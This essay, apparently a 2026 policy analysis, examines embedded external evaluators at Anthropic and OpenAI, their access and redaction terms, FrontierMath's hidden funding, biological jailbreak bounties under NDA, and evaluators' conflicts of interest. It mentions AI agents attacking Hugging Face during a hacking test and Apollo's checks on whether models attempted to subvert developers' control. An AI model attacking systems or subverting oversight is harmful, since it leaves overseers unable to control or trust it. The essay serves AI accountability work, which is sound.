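On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic's plans for slowing down included embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but work inside it. Amodei said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

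OpenAI's fuller statement a few days later was more guarded. OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings. But it also said the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and companies should be able to protect sensitive information. The restrictions OpenAI introduced in November are fairly consistent with this statement but much harder to reconcile with Altman's promise.

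In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, explains why this kind of access would matter. The paper argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, months before anyone else can. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator who receives only the model can't inspect those procedures. The Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since one of the models involved was internal and the attack depended on a shared software store that no outside tester would have seen.

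Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid much of the foundation for modern AI. The letter asked for:

- independent control of findings;
- broad access to the companies;
- protection from retaliation.

The demand for protection from retaliation addresses the problem that Wijk and colleagues had described a few weeks earlier. An evaluator with a firm right to publish may still hold back if the company can punish an unfavorable report by not inviting the evaluator back.

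At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, who should do them or what the evaluators may publish. A company could satisfy it by giving six evaluators unrestricted access to its building or by allowing a six-week review of selected documents.

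### What the companies asked for

In October Reuters reported that both companies had been asking for much more control than their public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

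Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but confirmed that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

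Neither reply really contradicts the report. Anthropic conceded that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI did not make clear whether it wanted approval over parts of a text. METR (2026) disclosed that, as recently as June, its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Still, the account of the talks comes from unnamed people, one of whom said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

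On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning how their internal parts fit together. The first two are ordinary things to protect, but excluding architecture could matter more because METR had used information about the design of companies' models to judge risk in its Frontier Risk Report.

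Anthropic gave up the veto it had held in the spring, so it can no longer stop METR from publishing findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the second level get less information, and those at the first do only narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that wrote the virology test mentioned earlier, started at the first level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, was also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in talks to join.

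Anthropic has a reason to start new evaluators on tighter terms, since it doesn't know how carefully they handle secrets, whereas it had worked with METR for years. But the arrangement also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable in their first report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, and the public would never see a report that Anthropic declined to approve. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by setting the criteria for better terms in advance and basing them on security and competence.

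### A report with most of the evidence removed

METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR worked on the report for 11 weeks from mid-August, with access to data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. The project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it, but the terms were similar. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, and Anthropic had the right to redact.

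METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The missing passages included the analysis of what might slow progress down, according to thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz.

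Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

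Under the test in the first section, commercial sensitivity isn't a reason for secrecy, but the roadmap is, because the whole industry might speed up if rivals copied Anthropic's methods. Secrecy prevents less of this if rivals would soon find the methods anyway, and competitors who also use AI in their research may not be far behind. The benefit of publishing is unusually large here because governments deciding whether to slow AI development need to know whether the speed-up is real, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the data.

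Probably only some of the redactions were justified. Details of the techniques that make research faster would help rivals speed up their own. Evidence about whether a shortage of computing power or data will soon slow progress seems much less useful to a rival and more useful to everybody else. Anthropic could promise to release the missing passages after a year or so, when most of them would have little value to a competitor. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

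### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for studying AI models' behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The access given to each of the four groups was very different. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

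| Evaluator | Access | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of models, for four months | Only agreed models, periods and questions; only approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
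| METR at OpenAI | Versions of one model in training, transcripts and monitoring records | Only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings public after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, safety tests, their results and related documents, for six weeks | Only approved models, documents and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
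| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, to study training as it happens | Described only in general terms | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI selected the reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and METR may decide what to look for in it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was narrower than METR's October proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour and, ideally, the same access as an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still had no agreed scope.

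Goodfire will act more as a consultant to OpenAI than as an inspector, helping it find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a group that helps train a model is badly placed to tell the public whether the training went well. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

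Apollo negotiated the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

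That promise is hard to enforce. An unfavourable fact about how a model was trained will often involve intellectual property, which OpenAI is permitted to withhold, and nobody outside could tell whether that was the real reason for withholding it. Apollo's main protection is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

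### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo accepted a special rule for anything it learns from OpenAI's staff. It works like this:

1. Apollo's evaluators may discuss confidential matters with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They must keep a record of formal conversations.
2. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.
3. Apollo may publish information based on a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently.
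4. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI refused and the logs were out of scope, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know there was a problem with the evidence, but probably not that monitoring had been off for a week.

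The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. Asking for confirmation is also normal in journalism, but a journalist with a good enough source can publish even if the company refuses to comment, while Apollo would need more than the source.

The rule also exposes the employee. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something, OpenAI learns what someone has revealed, and it might easily work out who from the short list of approved staff and the records of formal conversations. People with serious concerns have the most to lose. Private interviews, as METR proposed in October, would protect them better, and Apollo could still ask OpenAI to confirm the facts without revealing that an employee had supplied them.

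Some useful findings begin with this sort of information. If Apollo's evaluators heard in conversation about a gap like the one METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, they would need OpenAI's confirmation or the survey records.

### Retreat or first step

Many AI safety researchers concluded that OpenAI had gone back on Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system. She said to "imagine being an 'employee'" under those conditions.

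Slack messages matter because people wrote them before they knew an evaluator would read them. METR's November report on Anthropic drew on informal Slack polls in which staff estimated how much AI was speeding up their work. METR could see the answers and judge for itself that they were very weak evidence.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could approve individual members of some of the teams and set different terms for each group. thezvi welcomed the pilots as valuable work by credible groups, but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second project, which it hopes to begin in early 2027, would come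 closest by studying how test results affect decisions to release a model.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said that embedded evaluation had no settled standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

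The last point is probably true, since the Accord requires so little. Starting small is also reasonable, and Anthropic does so with new evaluators, but METR had already tested OpenAI's models for more than three years and had just spent part of the summer inside the company. Anthropic had given METR far wider access a month earlier, and the lack of industry standards doesn't explain that difference. In September, Altman had also promised something close to an employee's access rather than a pilot. The November terms are a retreat from that promise, though they improve on what OpenAI had allowed before.

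### The dispute with Apollo

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. He said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly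 identified a specific request OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong.

Without that detail it's hard to judge who is being unreasonable. But the two accounts are compatible, because even the largest training run a company has ever done is only one part of one model's training. If Apollo sees nothing else, it can't do what it set out to do. Evidence from a single run might support a claim about what that run rewarded, but it reveals very little about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so an evaluator who saw only one model's reinforcement learning could have missed them completely.

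How projects are selected for an evaluator matters as well as how much the evaluator sees. Suppose, as a made-up example, that models had attempted subversion in two out of twenty projects. An evaluator who examined one project at random would have a one in ten chance of picking one where this had happened. When the company chooses the project, the chance could be higher or lower, and readers can't tell which.

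Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result, which Apollo is free to publish, and the public would benefit somewhat from learning that OpenAI's claims about subversion remain unverified. But OpenAI has already benefited from announcing an independent assessment, and an inconclusive report is likely to get much less attention than the announcement did.

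Signing was still worthwhile for Apollo. It commits six people's time for four months and accepts limits on what they may repeat. In return, it sees training records that are closed to the public, and it kept the right to complain. The terms of METR's first tests in 2023 would have required an evaluator with the same grievance to keep quiet. The agreement will look worse if Apollo stops complaining in order to keep its place at OpenAI, or if OpenAI responds to the complaint by choosing an evaluator less likely to complain for the next phase.

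## When companies pay researchers and restrict what they say

In return for access, the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic accepted limits on what they may say. AI companies also pay outside researchers for work under contracts that keep some of it secret. These researchers could lose income if they break confidentiality, and sometimes they may not tell colleagues who is paying them.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

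FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it from very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It measures models' capability rather than their safety.

OpenAI paid for most of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see both the problems and the solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Neither side disclosed the price. One reader guessed from Epoch's job advertisements that it was between $400,000 and $2 million.

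Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, and received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the answers. Epoch gave those details in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement.

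The mathematicians had also signed NDAs. Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in shared online editors, to prevent leaks. It told some, but not all, of them that an AI company was providing money, and it didn't name the company. The post's author believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the tests. The mathematicians were taking care to keep the problems from AI companies, but OpenAI had access to most of the solutions.

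Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention an AI company but not name OpenAI. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but Epoch was responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch had made a mistake and said it should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition.

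Keeping the problems secret made sense because a benchmark loses its value once models can learn the answers. That reason didn't apply to the funder's name, which nobody could have used to do harm. Under the test in the first section, even a small benefit would have justified publishing it. The actual benefit was larger, because contributors needed the name to decide whether to take part and readers needed it to judge o3's score.

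### Why a mathematics test worried people concerned with safety

Some contributors probably thought they were building a system to warn the public when AI became dangerously capable. Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought OpenAI had instead gained a tool for making its models more capable.

They worried more about repeated testing during development than about a single test of a finished model. A company that has the questions and answers can test many small or half-trained models and keep only the changes that raise the score. If Epoch had held the answers and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good each model was, but much less about which changes had helped.

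Besiroglu said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train its models on the problems. Readers told him to get it in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it and companies often train on test material without noticing. A promise not to train also doesn't rule out using the scores to choose between models.

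That kind of choice can inflate a score even if nobody breaks the promise. Suppose that OpenAI tests 20 versions of a model on 250 problems, and each version can really solve 25% of problems like these. Some versions will score higher by luck. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 30% on average, so a company that reports only that version will overstate its ability by about five percentage points. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but its access made it possible.

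OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure, but he said in January that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch was still developing that set. Besiroglu's first comment had described the holdout set as already allowing independent checks, so readers could easily have thought the safeguard was in place when OpenAI announced its score.

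A holdout of 50 problems is enough to catch serious fraud. If a model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 4% on the holdout, something would clearly be wrong. But 50 problems are too few to catch the five-point exaggeration described above, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could easily score anywhere from 18% to 32% on them.

Some people who objected to the secrecy did not think FrontierMath was harmful. One reader asked why it mattered when OpenAI already had a huge supply of hard problems to train on. Others answered that difficult, carefully checked tests are much scarcer than training data. Another reader thought the benefit of showing the world how fast AI was improving probably outweighed any acceleration, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to hide the arrangement. This last view seems about right. A single mathematics benchmark probably made little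 difference to how soon dangerous AI arrives, but people who feared otherwise had a right to decide whether to work on it, and Epoch took that decision away from them.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information. It also contacted the FrontierMath contributors individually.

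These changes address the concealment but leave the business relationship as it was. OpenAI kept ownership of the 300 problems and commissioned another, even harder set. Epoch didn't promise to refuse contracts that give a company access to the answers. When readers asked about another benchmark Epoch was developing for computer tasks, an employee guessed that it would stay private "to the extent this is feasible for us", but stressed that this wasn't a commitment.

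One reader suggested exposing hidden contracts by letting anyone ask a research group whether it had an undisclosed funder. The group would answer yes, no or "can't reply". If groups with nothing to hide always answered no, "can't reply" would be a warning. This would work only if groups answered routinely, and a strict enough contract could forbid them to take part, but answering would be almost no burden for an honest group.

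### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid bug bounties to outsiders who find and report security flaws. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered researchers payment for finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical risks that its safeguards should block. OpenAI chose participants from its own list of trusted testers and from applicants, who had to describe their experience and submit a short plan. All participants had to sign an NDA that covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

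OpenAI used the same rewards and secrecy clause in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) that September, and kept the clause in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* the following April. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward, but still required participants to sign an NDA.

| Announced | Model | Challenge | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts |
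| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five questions on biology | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion. Most participants will probably earn little. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 will earn $1,250 on average, before accounting for the time they spend. They must also keep quiet whether or not they win.

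An NDA usually protects information that its owner shares with someone else. In these bounties, the researcher produces most of the confidential information, often by testing a model that the public can already use. OpenAI pays for both the finding and the researcher's silence about it.

There is a very good case for keeping some of what the researchers find secret. A working jailbreak, or a dangerous answer it produced, is clearly what Bostrom calls a data hazard. Outsiders also lose little by not seeing the jailbreak prompt, as long as they can find out whether the safeguard works.

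### What could still be published

OpenAI's secrecy clause is broader than this danger requires. It covers "findings" and "communications" as well as prompts, so a participant apparently can't reveal that a jailbreak exists, or that OpenAI was slow to fix it. OpenAI didn't say in its September 2025 or July 2026 announcements whether anyone had won an earlier round, so readers of the second can't tell whether it doubled the reward because nobody was succeeding or because it wanted more of the reports it was already getting.

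OpenAI could publish the following without giving away an attack:

- how many people it admitted, and roughly how many hours they spent testing;
- how many universal jailbreaks and partial successes they found;
- how severe each one was;
- how long OpenAI took to fix it, and whether the finder confirmed that the fix worked.

The number of testers matters even if none of them beats the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is weak enough that each tester has an independent 5% chance of beating it. Ten testers would all fail about 60% of the time, so their failure would be only weak evidence that the safeguard works. A hundred testers would all fail less than 1% of the time.

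For severity, OpenAI could adapt the Frontier Model Forum's method for rating cyber jailbreaks, which assessors can apply without printing the prompt.

Publishing some of these facts before the flaw is fixed carries a small risk. News that somebody has beaten the safeguards might encourage others to try, and a description of the weak point might show them where to start. OpenAI could avoid most of this risk by waiting until it has fixed the flaw, or by publishing totals every six months. If a flaw can't be fixed, there is a stronger case for telling the public that it exists, because governments and customers may need other protections.

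Other AI developers need more detail about flaws than the public does, and need it sooner. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) notes that a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others. It proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for the researchers who look for flaws, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Under OpenAI's NDA, a researcher who suspects that a jailbreak also works on other companies' models has to rely on OpenAI to warn them. OpenAI can do so through the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum reaches only its members. A better contract would let the researcher report the flaw confidentially to any affected developer.

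### OpenAI's terms for paid evaluators

Outside evaluators often do longer and broader work than bounty hunters, but they too can be paid while being restricted in what they say. OpenAI set out its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). It offers all its outside evaluators payment in cash, free use of its models or both, though some decline. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. The evaluators sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy.

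OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. In one, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement count as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may use the work for non-commercial research and publication, but only with OpenAI's written approval. Results from a version of a model that is never released to the public can remain confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model. A milder extract ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

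OpenAI published the extracts, which let readers learn about restrictions that evaluators might not have been free to describe. It had also been fairly open about one earlier project. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its estimate of how dangerous a modified version could become. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest, so readers could see some of the disagreement as well as the final result.

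The approval right is harder to defend. A company should be able to correct mistakes, but it can do that by commenting on a draft. If it can block publication over accuracy, it could stop an evaluator from publishing a result because they disagree about what the result means.

The promise that pay doesn't depend on results is valuable, but it covers only the current job. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 for an assessment and expects four more from the same company. If the company stops hiring the evaluator because of a harsh report, the evaluator still receives the full fee for that report but loses $1.2 million in future work. Unpaid evaluators can also lose future access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged, but they don't lose income they need to pay their staff.

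### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, which owns Faculty, as an embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It cited the urgency of the task, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the oddity of a company choosing one arrangement while saying another would be better.

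There is another financial tie besides the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the product that Faculty is supposed to criticise. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

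Evaluators addressed this kind of conflict in the open letter they published on the day of the Accenture announcement. They asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no "other significant commercial business with them", and accept no payment that depends on the findings. The letter doesn't forbid all payment, so an ordinary fee to Accenture could meet its conditions. The joint business group does not appear to meet them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggested this.

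In October Anthropic listed independence among its requirements, and said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that requirement because it is large and has many other clients. But an evaluator can survive without a client and still very much want to keep it. Accenture has staff, money and knowledge of how businesses use AI, and its work may well make Claude safer. But the public should give less weight to a favourable report from Accenture than to the same report from an evaluator with nothing to sell.

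### Evaluators who live on donations

METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, its founder, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Barnes listed METR's free use of the companies' models among its remaining conflicts of interest.

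Refusing the companies' money makes hiring harder for METR. It needs people who understand the latest training methods well enough to challenge a company's arguments, and those people could work for the companies instead. Barnes described recruitment as the main limit on METR's work and said rising pay at AI companies made fundraising part of the problem.

In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. METR's supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. Its funding shows that one evaluator can work on a large scale without charging the companies it assesses, but a dozen might not be able to, since new groups wouldn't have METR's reputation and would be asking many of the same donors.

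Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies and a charity tied to them backed a group called "Cleaner Futures". METR's own test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and thinks many would. He openly scorns the idea that AI might destroy humanity, which much of METR's work takes seriously, but his point about money doesn't depend on that.

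A more specific allegation, by a writer named Kevin Bass, spread online in September 2026. He claimed that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. It later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could make it worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said his organisation had not received the shares. METR's website names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, though the list isn't complete.

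Even if the claim were true, this would be a weaker conflict than Accenture's, because METR would not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value and Anthropic couldn't cancel the donation after a bad report. A foundation with shares in Anthropic would have more to give away if the company did well, but it might also fund METR because it wants someone to find the company's faults. The danger is greatest if one such donor supplies a large part of METR's budget, because losing that donor could force METR to lay off staff. METR could help people judge this by publishing how much each major donor gives and whether the donor has a stake in a company METR assesses.

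Donors who think AI could cause a catastrophe may favour evaluators who agree with them, and shared views are harder to disclose than shareholdings. This could make reports too alarming as easily as too lenient. Evaluators paid by the companies they assess face a more predictable pressure to understate risks, since a client rarely wants to hear that its product is dangerous.

If AI companies paid evaluators through a common fund, evaluators wouldn't have to please a particular client to earn their income, which would be steadier than donations. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for such a fund, called the AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. But the Forum's members are AI companies and appoint its directors, so they should not also control who gets the grants. Someone else would need to match evaluators to companies too, because an evaluator that a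 company can turn away has a reason to stay on good terms with it, no matter who pays. Reuters reported in October that experts were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them.

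## Company staff who know and may not say

Researchers at AI companies usually see more than any outside evaluator. In return, they accept confidentiality terms that cover most of what they learn at work, and the employer that sets those terms also controls their pay and whether they can publish. An evaluator can turn down a contract and do other work, but an employee who objects to the terms may have to give up the job.

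### Research that stays inside

Outsiders can't count the safety research that companies don't publish, so most of the evidence comes from staff, who disagree. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected several accounts of OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems but most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). He added that other staff might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, also a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

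French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen mostly saw work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, while Gao was describing a narrower field. Adler's account is harder to reconcile with Gao's, unless the treatment depended on the project or the person.

A former policy researcher said that OpenAI had made approval to publish harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, another former employee similarly described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said the review process also affected which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on something they might not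 be able to publish. Some research was therefore never done, and it would not appear even in a complete list of OpenAI's unpublished papers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. The embargo covered generative AI research in general, so the report doesn't show how many of the delayed papers were about safety.

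Everyone can eventually read an embargoed paper, but six months is a long time in this field. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A delay meant to protect Gemini's reputation also has no safety benefit for the public.

Anthropic seems to decide case by case. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company would publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. Another senior researcher said much the same in 2025, and added that teams weighed how useful a result was against the effort of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, but their accounts were consistent despite being about two years apart.

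The evidence from 2026 is mixed as well. OpenAI published research on how well developers can monitor a model's reasoning, and released the tests it had used. But months before the attack on Hugging Face, two of its employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter from members of Congress that gives this account, citing The New York Times. Other developers could have used the warning to check their own monitoring before the attack, and describing the gap in general terms would have revealed very little.

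### What a count of papers can measure

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at what companies do publish. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and sorted them into eight categories. For much of the analysis, they divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

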